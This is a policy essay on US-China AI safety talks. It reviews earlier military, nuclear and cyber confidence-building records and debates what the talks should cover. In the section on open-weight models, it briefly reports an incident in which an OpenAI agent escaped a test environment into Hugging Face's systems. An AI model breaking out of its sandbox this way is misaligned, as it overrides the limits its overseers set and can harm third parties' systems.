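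Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced two further memoranda in November 2014. One created a voluntary system for the two countries to notify each other of major military activities, starting with new defence policies and the observation of exercises. The other set rules for encounters between ships, and the two sides extended it to aircraft in September 2015. Neither memorandum requires notice of ballistic missile launches, which Washington and Moscow have given each other since 1988. China chose to give the United States some warning before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

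The encounter rules did not prevent dangerous flying. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American commanders reported a sharp fall after Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November. The rules had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that Beijing told its pilots to be more careful.

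In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing responded by cancelling talks between regional commanders, talks between defence policy officials and the yearly maritime meetings. The two militaries had last held the maritime meetings in December 2021, by video (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2021). Beijing also suspended cooperation in five civilian fields, including climate change and drug control, but left the 2008 telephone link in place.

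Six months later that link failed for political reasons. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China's defence ministry refused. It later said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

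The maritime talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024. The head of the American delegation called them his command's main way to discuss operational safety directly with the Chinese military, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*. In November 2025 the two sides reviewed typical encounters at a meeting in Hawaii (Xinhua's *China, US hold military maritime working group meeting* (2025)). But critics cited in Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024* (2024) note that the commitments are not binding and that politics has already interrupted the talks once.

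Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for more military channels that same month (Pritchett, *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit*, 2025). At the September 2026 summit, the two militaries pledged to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention*, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. The negotiators were still at work in mid-November. The Russian magazine Profil (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, attributed the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration.

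### Chinese objections and the American reply

Chinese authors have argued for decades that transparency is riskier for the weaker side. Li Bin, an arms-control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has explained that a country with few nuclear weapons benefits from keeping their number uncertain. An enemy that does not know how many missiles exist, or where they are, cannot be confident of destroying them all in a first strike. A country with thousands of warheads can publish the total at little risk, but a country with a small force that did the same might lose its ability to retaliate.

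Another objection is that safety rules treat foreign surveillance as normal. Ren Xiaofeng and Cheng Xizhong, writing in *Marine Policy* in 2005, treated foreign military surveillance in a country's exclusive economic zone as a threat to its security. From that point of view, agreeing on how closely a fighter may approach a spy plane would mean accepting the spy plane's presence. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

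Chinese officials also tend to say that political trust should come before mechanisms. Chinese officers have long named three obstacles to better military relations: American arms sales to Taiwan, surveillance near China's coast, and American laws that restrict contact between the two militaries. If a crisis line makes provocation safer, they see little reason to keep it open for a government that has just provoked them, and refusing a call becomes a way to punish that government.

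Austin answered at the same Singapore conference, "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity." American officials argue that their aircraft will keep flying where they believe the law allows, so the only open question is whether the pilots on both sides survive their encounters. They add that secrecy harms China too, because a rival that cannot count China's missiles will plan for the highest plausible number.

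The Americans have the better argument about trust, since US and Soviet naval officers kept meeting even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Chinese argument about unequal burdens is harder to answer, and the United States made a version of it when it had more secrets to protect than the other side.

### The nuclear laboratory exchange

American and Chinese weapons scientists were in contact long before they had a formal programme. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives a participant's account in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). In the early 1980s, he writes, China let Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, walk through the tunnels at its Lop Nur nuclear test site. Agnew took home rock samples because American seismologists wanted to know how the ground there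 transmitted the shock of an explosion. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what visitors learned about the site's geology and tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

In July 1994 the State Department asked the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, to start regular exchanges with China. That October, Hecker led a delegation to Mianyang, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. He found his hosts candid and curious. He did not know that the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week.

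Hecker wanted to begin with basic science to build trust. Officials in Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. They limited the work to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material, and put a group from six agencies in charge of approving it. Even at its peak, American funding covered the equivalent of only two full-time scientists a year at each laboratory.

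Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, described the projects from Sandia, where she managed the China work:

- Securing nuclear material. In July 1998 the two sides planned to demonstrate a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material near Beijing. China supplied the building, the material and instruments to measure it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and accounting software.
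- Export controls. In August 1997 Americans explained how their laboratories help the government decide which nuclear technologies to control. Eighteen scientists made a 28-hour journey from Mianyang to attend, and China issued new export rules the same week.
- Tracing releases. Both sides compared computer models that use weather data to trace airborne material back to its source, which is useful for detecting a secret nuclear test.

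China declined one American proposal, made in 1996, to jointly analyse seismic signals from mining blasts in both countries. The aim was to keep monitors of the nuclear test ban from mistaking such blasts for nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests feared that the data would help outsiders work out the yields of past tests. The fear was reasonable, given what American seismologists had wanted from Agnew's rocks.

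A scandal that began outside the programme ended it. In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had shown the CIA in 1995 that China held detailed information about the W88, an American warhead for submarine missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China* summarises the committee's public report of May 1999, which found that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads. Beijing replied that it had never stolen nuclear secrets from any country, according to the Arms Control Association.

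The Cox Report also alleged that exchange visits helped Chinese intelligence target American scientists, but it did not trace any particular loss to the visits. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence. It found that spying had given China classified information and had probably sped up its weapons work, more likely by informing Chinese designs than by letting China copy American ones. However, nobody had shown that the exchange was responsible for the spying. The panel also saw potential value in the laboratory contacts and recommended a separate assessment of them.

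By then the exchange was collapsing. Chinese institutes began postponing joint work in February 1999, and a senior Chinese arms-control official cancelled a visit to Sandia, saying his presence would inflame passions further. Beijing then broke off contact with the American laboratories for several years, and Congress and American agencies also strongly discouraged such contact.

Later attempts to revive the programme failed because the two sides could not agree on how to describe the earlier cooperation. Hecker recounts that General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's nuclear weapons programme, wanted a letter stating that it had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The wording mattered personally to the scientists behind China's bombs. Many people in China believed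 the Cox Report, so even the scientists' family and friends suspected them of having copied the weapons.

Civilian work lasted longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept working with its Chinese counterpart, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Academics such as John Lewis of Stanford University also continued to meet Chinese weapons scientists. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting the laboratory exchange with less sensitive subjects (Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014)). But Hecker wrote in 2026 that the exchange had never recovered.

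Hecker helped to create the programme and wants more cooperation of the same kind, so his account is sympathetic. He credits the programme with improving security in China's civilian nuclear industry. But he acknowledges that the Americans do not know how many of these improvements China's weapons sites adopted, because they lost direct contact with those sites.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

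On 25 September 2015, Obama announced alongside Xi in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, according to remarks published by the USC US-China Institute. The pledge covered theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary espionage against governments and armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* lists two supporting promises. Each country would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity, and senior officials would meet twice a year to review those responses.

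Both governments had reasons to reach a deal before the summit. Obama had just called Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", and his administration was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals.

The best-known measurement of what followed is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It covers 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and 182 of the intrusions affected American organisations. FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016 (FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016)). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

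The timing does not fit that conclusion well, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye proposed several causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces, bringing scattered hacking units under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for private ends. Security companies had also exposed Chinese hacking groups in detail, including a military unit that FireEye itself identified in 2013.

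Some officials in the Obama administration put more weight on American pressure. MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks* reports that they based this view on the indictment of five Chinese military officers in May 2014, just before the count began to drop. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, thought all of these causes had contributed, including the threat of sanctions just before the pledge, according to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*.

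The data may also exaggerate the fall. FireEye relied largely on its own customers and investigations, so hackers who became stealthier or moved to other victims would have appeared to stop. A critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* objected that the sample was small. FireEye also found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. China probably did reduce commercial hacking, and the pledge probably confirmed a change already under way.

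The new dialogue started well. In June 2016 China sent senior officials to the second round even though the American homeland security secretary had withdrawn after a mass shooting in Orlando. But the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with another forum, which met only once, in October 2017. In late 2018, during the trade war, an official of the US National Security Agency said publicly that China was breaking the pledge. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies in many countries, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations.

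The 2015 pledge had no agreed method for identifying who was behind an intrusion and no penalty for a breach. It relied mainly on the threat of American sanctions, which Washington could give up in exchange for something else. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into American telephone networks, because officials feared damaging a trade deal. The pledge did not cover that kind of spying, but the same bargaining could weaken any promise that depends on sanctions.

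### What this record predicts for an AI channel

The message will probably get through, but Chinese leaders are likely to take time deciding how to reply. In 2023 the telephone line worked, but China's defence ministry did not want to talk. American officials should expect no more than an acknowledgement in the first hours of an AI incident, and should put everything the other side needs to know in the first message. Civilians may answer faster than the military has, and a vice-premier responsible for trade has led the Chinese side so far. But neither government's September statement named the office that will answer.

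Scheduled meetings are more likely than the hotline to be suspended in a political dispute. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled talks, a public step it could later reverse, but kept the hotline connected. Climate talks stopped the same day, even though their subject was civilian. The AI dialogue is prominent and began within the trade negotiations, so either government could suspend it over Taiwan or tariffs.

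In the United States, the greater danger is a scandal like the one over the Cox Report. CSIS reports that three American AI developers have complained of distillation attacks, in which a competitor trains a model on their models' answers, and Washington has accused China of such attacks. If American experts show Chinese counterparts how they test for dangerous abilities and a Chinese model later improves, a member of Congress is likely to link the improvement to the exchange.

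The US-China exchanges that survived or resumed dealt with regular, practical work. The two navies still encountered each other at sea after each break in the maritime talks, and nuclear regulators still had reactors to inspect. AI testers might have similar work if they met often to compare the same few tests.

They could also keep a joint record of what each side showed the other, who approved it and what each side gained, and sign it while relations are good. Brooks had no such record when General Qian asked him to confirm that the laboratory exchange had been legal and useful to both countries.

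## Deciding what the talks are for and what stays off the agenda

In September 2026 the two governments promised only to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. Almost any conversation would satisfy that, so officials preparing a session have to choose a narrower purpose. Analysts have proposed a standing exchange of information, agreed red lines for use in a crisis, and negotiated limits on what both countries build, while sceptics doubt that the talks are worth the risk. The purpose also affects what belongs on the agenda, because a dispute over chips would be normal in a negotiation but could wreck an exchange between specialists.

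Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control. It is therefore sensible to judge them by whether they make the rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate.

### Exchange with nothing traded

In a July 2026 commentary for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander make the most modest proposal. Technical specialists from government agencies in both countries would be in regular contact to share research, plans and methods for assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. Neither side would make concessions in return for what the other does. They adopt two topics that the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer had suggested, a shared understanding of risk and best practices for reducing it. For instance, an American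 team might explain how it tests a model for hacking ability, and a Chinese team might explain how its regulators register and test models.

The proposal rests on parallel action, in which each side acts for its own reasons and tells the other what it is doing, without making its action conditional on the other's. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". He thinks that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now, and that domestic decisions will have the most effect. He still thinks talks can help both countries build safer systems and show each government what the other is doing about safety, so that neither assumes its rival has abandoned safety to win a race.

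Sheehan does not ask either government to trust the other. The Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but specialists who question each other at length can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on defences against it. This makes them more confident that the other side understands the risk, but does not tell them what it intends to do.

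Sheehan also expects each country to learn from the other. Research on the safety of frontier models is more established in the United States, but China has several years' experience of making companies register and test their models. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, and Sheehan would judge them by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he suggests, Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The figures are illustrative, since nobody can measure safety that precisely.

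MacCarthy and Schonander cite as a precedent the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. Each president had his own reasons for keeping humans in control of the decision to use them, and neither made his policy depend on the other's. The governments negotiated only when and how to announce their positions. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, arrive at a similar design based on the record of the naval talks. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and the talks are useful to both.

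*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more self-interested argument. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. This is a good argument for persuading doubters in Washington, but Chu also spoke of exploiting China's vulnerabilities, which gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

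### Red lines and crisis management

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, wants the talks to produce a "crisis management mechanism". According to Brookings, he wants the two governments to define red lines, meaning conduct that neither should engage in or tolerate. The red lines would cover AI-enabled hacking, biological security, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use of AI by third parties.

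Red lines would help most when officials have little time. Suppose an AI agent from one country shuts down part of the other's power grid. If the governments have already agreed that power grids are off limits, the first country has a reason to call at once and explain, and the second would learn something if no call came. Without an agreement, officials would have to argue about whether anyone had broken a rule while still trying to find out what had happened.

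Some Chinese scholars favour measures of this kind. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two countries therefore need to agree which uses are unacceptable. His colleague Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes that they identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable hacking with AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would share methods on equal terms but would not be a passive participant in a framework that the United States had defined alone.

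These scholars do not speak for their government, and Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not published a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase of talks cannot deliver red lines. Their caution fits the record of the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, which set a red line without an agreed way to identify who had crossed it.

A slower route may be more realistic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing drawing on Triolo's work, predicts a process of at least one to two years. The process could combine technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures, starting with risks that both sides already recognise.

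### Negotiated limits

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, wants an eventual agreement that would constrain both countries, but argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not accept one yet. Writing before the Beijing summit in May, he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States, close enough to hope to catch up. He thinks Beijing therefore values safety talks mainly as a way to obtain technology. In his view, it would resist any agreement that slowed its progress, and the United States could not verify its compliance if it signed one.

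McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope that a stronger China cooperates. It could wait for a disaster that frightens Beijing as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Moscow. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", tightening the controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He favours pressure because China might accept limits on its own models in exchange for modest limits on American ones if it felt threatened by American AI. Meanwhile, he would hold talks only on safety, to build relationships for a later negotiation.

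The weak point of his plan is the assumption that a country far behind would agree to stay there. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up in numbers. A Chinese government two years behind might instead spend more on its own chips, and an American government with that lead would have less reason to accept limits on itself.

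Others want the governments to discuss limits now. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged them to use the September talks to explore controlling the speed of frontier development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development that month but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A limit that applied in both countries would ease that worry. But Trump played down the need to slow the technology and told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

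In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes duties that companies would have to meet before releasing a model. This is milder because it would govern how they launch a model without restricting whether they may build it.

### The sceptics

In *AI Dialogue with China*, the American think tank R Street welcomes talks but advises against signing anything. It fears that friendly discussions will drift into binding limits that restrain only the side that honours them. Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the other signatories had spent years shaping their navies around the rules. Its second is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects limits on AI to be even harder to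 verify, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage for inspectors to measure.

The biological example is strong. The naval one is less clear, because for much of the period the United States did not build all the ships the treaties allowed. Both examples are evidence against limits that governments cannot check or enforce, but not against exchanging information. R Street itself supports crisis channels and voluntary norms.

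Other sceptics object to the exchange itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor, an American news site, that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Opinion in Congress does not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican senator, supports the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, is open to them but wants to see details.

Some Chinese commentators suspect Washington of using the talks to stay ahead, much as McGuire suspects Beijing of using them to catch up. Asia Times quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, who expected the September talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no easing of export controls. He believes Washington wants global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. A commentary in Global Times accused the United States of trying to prolong its advantage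 for as long as possible.

Of these objections, the risk of leaks is the most relevant to an exchange between specialists. The delegations can reduce it by discussing how to organise a test but not sharing its most sensitive contents. The worry that talks give Beijing time is serious only if Washington postpones other measures during the talks.

### What exchange without obligation can change

There is little evidence that official exchange changes how either country develops AI, partly because the governments have done so little of it. Chinese interest in extreme risks grew during the lapse in official talks. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's findings.

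No agreement with the United States required that work, which fits Sheehan's view that each country will act for its own reasons. But no official dialogue led to it either. Published research and unofficial meetings may have been enough to prompt it.

Sharing information is therefore most likely to help people who already want to reduce a risk but lack a good method. A laboratory that plans to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge could test them better after learning about others' mistakes. But a government that wants its companies to release a model is unlikely to hold it back because of such an exchange.

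Greater awareness could also make competition worse. If American officials learned that a leading Chinese company hardly tests its models, they might urge American developers to hurry. Sheehan's argument works best if both sides turn out to be more careful than their rivals had feared.

### Whether exchange leads to agreement

MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and restrictions on releases only after exchanges had restored a minimum of trust. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough if the technology develops in a dangerous direction. Fudan University also takes a long view, and values the May summit for sustaining dialogue and developing a shared understanding of bottom lines. R Street fears that talks will lead to commitments, as these authors hope they will.

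The precedents do not settle which of them is right. In Europe, voluntary notices led to inspections only once Moscow was willing to accept them, and the US-China naval talks have not led to limits on either navy. Exchanging information seems to help by having methods ready when leaders want an agreement, but it can do little to persuade them to seek one.

Exchanging information could also become a substitute for agreement. Regular meetings and friendly statements let leaders feel that someone is dealing with the problem, and AI models may change a lot between sessions. The delegations could guard against this by naming in advance a finding that would make them reconsider whether exchange is enough, such as a model in either country that gives a beginner real help with a biological weapon. Neither side would have to promise what it would do next.

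### Keeping safety apart from the technology contest

Bessent has said the two countries must "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reported in November. The difficulty of doing so is evident in his own job, which covers both the trade talks and the AI dialogue.

The competition intensified in the months after the May summit. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that came close to the leading American ones, and Bessent then suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Xiao lists other measures from this period. For example, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned internal use of the model. In October the United States ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and China's commerce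 ministry objected strongly, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session. Waiting seems to do little harm, since most rules can be delayed two weeks. But frequent meetings would leave few dates for announcing new measures, and critics in Congress would call any delay a concession.

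A November dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for possibly diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, shows how that criticism might sound. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)).

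### Chip export controls and "chips for safety"

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad that use them. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US government announced a rule to restrict these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

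The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department therefore helped write a major new restriction on Chinese AI while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with China.

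Beijing objected but did not cancel the meeting. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said they departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). There is no record of a working session on AI that month, but nothing published connects this to the rule.

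The case for discussing chips in the AI dialogue is that China cares about them most. McGuire writes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly described American chip controls as the biggest constraint on their AI. If Washington refuses to discuss them, Chinese delegates may see little reason to take the rest of the agenda seriously. Triolo adds that "sharper competitive denial" harms diplomacy, and that supporters of tighter controls have not explained how safety talks would survive that harm.

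Advocates of exchange and advocates of pressure agree that chips should stay off the agenda, even though they disagree about whether to tighten chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander fear that discussing chips would turn a technical meeting into a negotiation. McGuire expects China to use the subject to win concessions.

A "chips for safety" deal would go further than discussion, with the United States loosening its chip export controls and China promising stronger safety measures. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider it, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they have not stopped China from creating powerful AI. Supporters could add that Washington already allows some chip sales to China without asking for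 safety measures in return, such as the limited exports of Nvidia's H200 it approved in January 2026.

Singer rejects such a trade, and Sheehan explains why it would probably fail. Making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort by people who want to succeed, so a country that agreed to it only as a reluctant concession would do it badly. The trade would also be unequal, because the United States could count the chips it delivered but not get them back, while China could quietly neglect a safety promise that outsiders can barely check.

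Anthropic makes a different argument against loosening controls. If Chinese models catch up, the company says, developers in both countries will feel pressure to release products faster and spend less time on safety. The argument is plausible, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors.

Chinese delegates will probably raise chips even if chips are off the agenda. The two sides could agree beforehand that either may state its position once, for the record, and that any reply should wait for the trade talks. This arrangement would be more convincing if different officials handled the two sets of talks.

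### Open-weight models

Limits on open-weight models are the hardest subject to leave off the agenda, because Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Releasing an open-weight model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would defeat that aim, whatever the governments agreed afterwards.

MacCarthy and Schonander still advise Washington not to press China on open models. Chinese companies use these models to spread their technology at home and abroad, so Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. The American position would also be inconsistent, because the United States does not restrict its own open models and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 credits them with "geostrategic value". For a similar reason, Cai objects to using AI security as an all-purpose excuse to treat open models as a security threat.

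Open models can help defenders too. Xiao cites a reported incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

Washington could restrict access to foreign open models without Beijing's consent. Tech Policy Press's *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face host these models only if the models pass American safety certification. The rule would reduce casual access, but a determined group could still download a model from a host outside American control.

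MacCarthy and Schonander note that nobody has found a reliable way to keep an open model's safeguards in place once users modify it, and the dialogue can usefully take up this technical problem. The delegations could also ask what test result would lead developers in each country to keep a model's weights private. The question applies equally to American and Chinese companies, and answering it would not commit either government to a limit.

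### Chinese access to American models

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for sharing its Mythos model with selected organisations. According to Brookings, it covered 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026, and no Chinese organisation was among them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to a successor, Mythos 5, and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

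Giving China access to AI models that find software flaws could help defend both countries, because Chinese banks and hospitals use some of the same software as American ones, and an attack that begins in one country can spread to the other. But attackers could use the same models to find flaws to exploit. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions protect themselves, but would keep it off the agenda because it is, in Triolo's words, "politically radioactive" in Washington.

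Officials could share warnings about software flaws without sharing the AI model that found them. Xiao lists vulnerability notification among the subjects for a future communication channel. When a developer repairs widely used software, Chinese users can install the repair like anyone else. Flaws with no repair yet are harder to handle, because the other government could use a warning to attack systems that still have them.

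### Accusations of copying by distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, costs much less than building the same abilities from scratch. Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones, Asia Times reported. After Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

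Distillation is worth discussing for safety as well as commercial reasons. A copied model may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, in which case restricting access to the original would protect nobody. Ignoring the subject could also reduce support for the dialogue in Congress, where Blumenthal already expects theft.

However, a session on distillation would quickly become an argument about what particular companies had done. The evidence is likely to be in American companies' records of how customers used their models, and the companies may not want to show those records to Chinese officials. Triolo also warns that publicly attributing China's progress to "illicit extraction" will make technical talks harder. Washington can pursue the accusations through sanctions and the trade talks, and American companies can close the accounts of customers they suspect.

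Guarding model weights against criminals is a better subject for the AI dialogue. Companies in both countries keep some weights private, and neither government wants a gang to steal them. American officials would still have to decide how much to tell the Chinese government about US defences, which they suspect it wants to get past.

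## Choosing who takes part

Whether a session on AI stays technical depends a good deal on who attends. In Geneva in May 2024 the two governments sent officials of similar rank who had different jobs and, by most American accounts, different aims. In 2026 the trade negotiators took over. They meet often and have access to both presidents, but they don't test AI models. The people who test them work for companies, laboratories and regulators, and few of them have an established role in the talks.

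### The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the summary the White House (2024) published the next day. China's summary, translated by Geopolitechs, lists Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, as co-chair with Chhabra and Center. He brought officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

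Chhabra and Center held ranks close to Yang's, but they worked on technology full time. Yang managed China's relations with a group of countries, and AI and American restrictions on China were two of the many subjects he handled.

The White House (2024) announced the meeting as talks on AI risk and safety. Singer, who organises unofficial US-China meetings on AI, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. China-US Focus also reports that the Chinese side sought to reverse American limits on technology transfers.

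The published lists only partly support this. Neither names anyone below the chairs, so they do not show how many technical experts either side brought. Both American chairs were policy officials, while four of the six Chinese bodies listed deal with technology or industry. According to the Chinese readout, China protested against American restrictions, but each side also explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them.

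There is less support for the claim in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) that the meeting focused on military applications of AI. Neither readout mentions military applications, and neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. The confusion may come from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that, according to the paper, helped prepare the meeting. Military uses could still have come up under the "other issues" mentioned in the Chinese readout.

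*In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, opens with the two sides' complaints about each other, the most newsworthy part of the readouts. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who had worked in the Obama White House, later called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the results.

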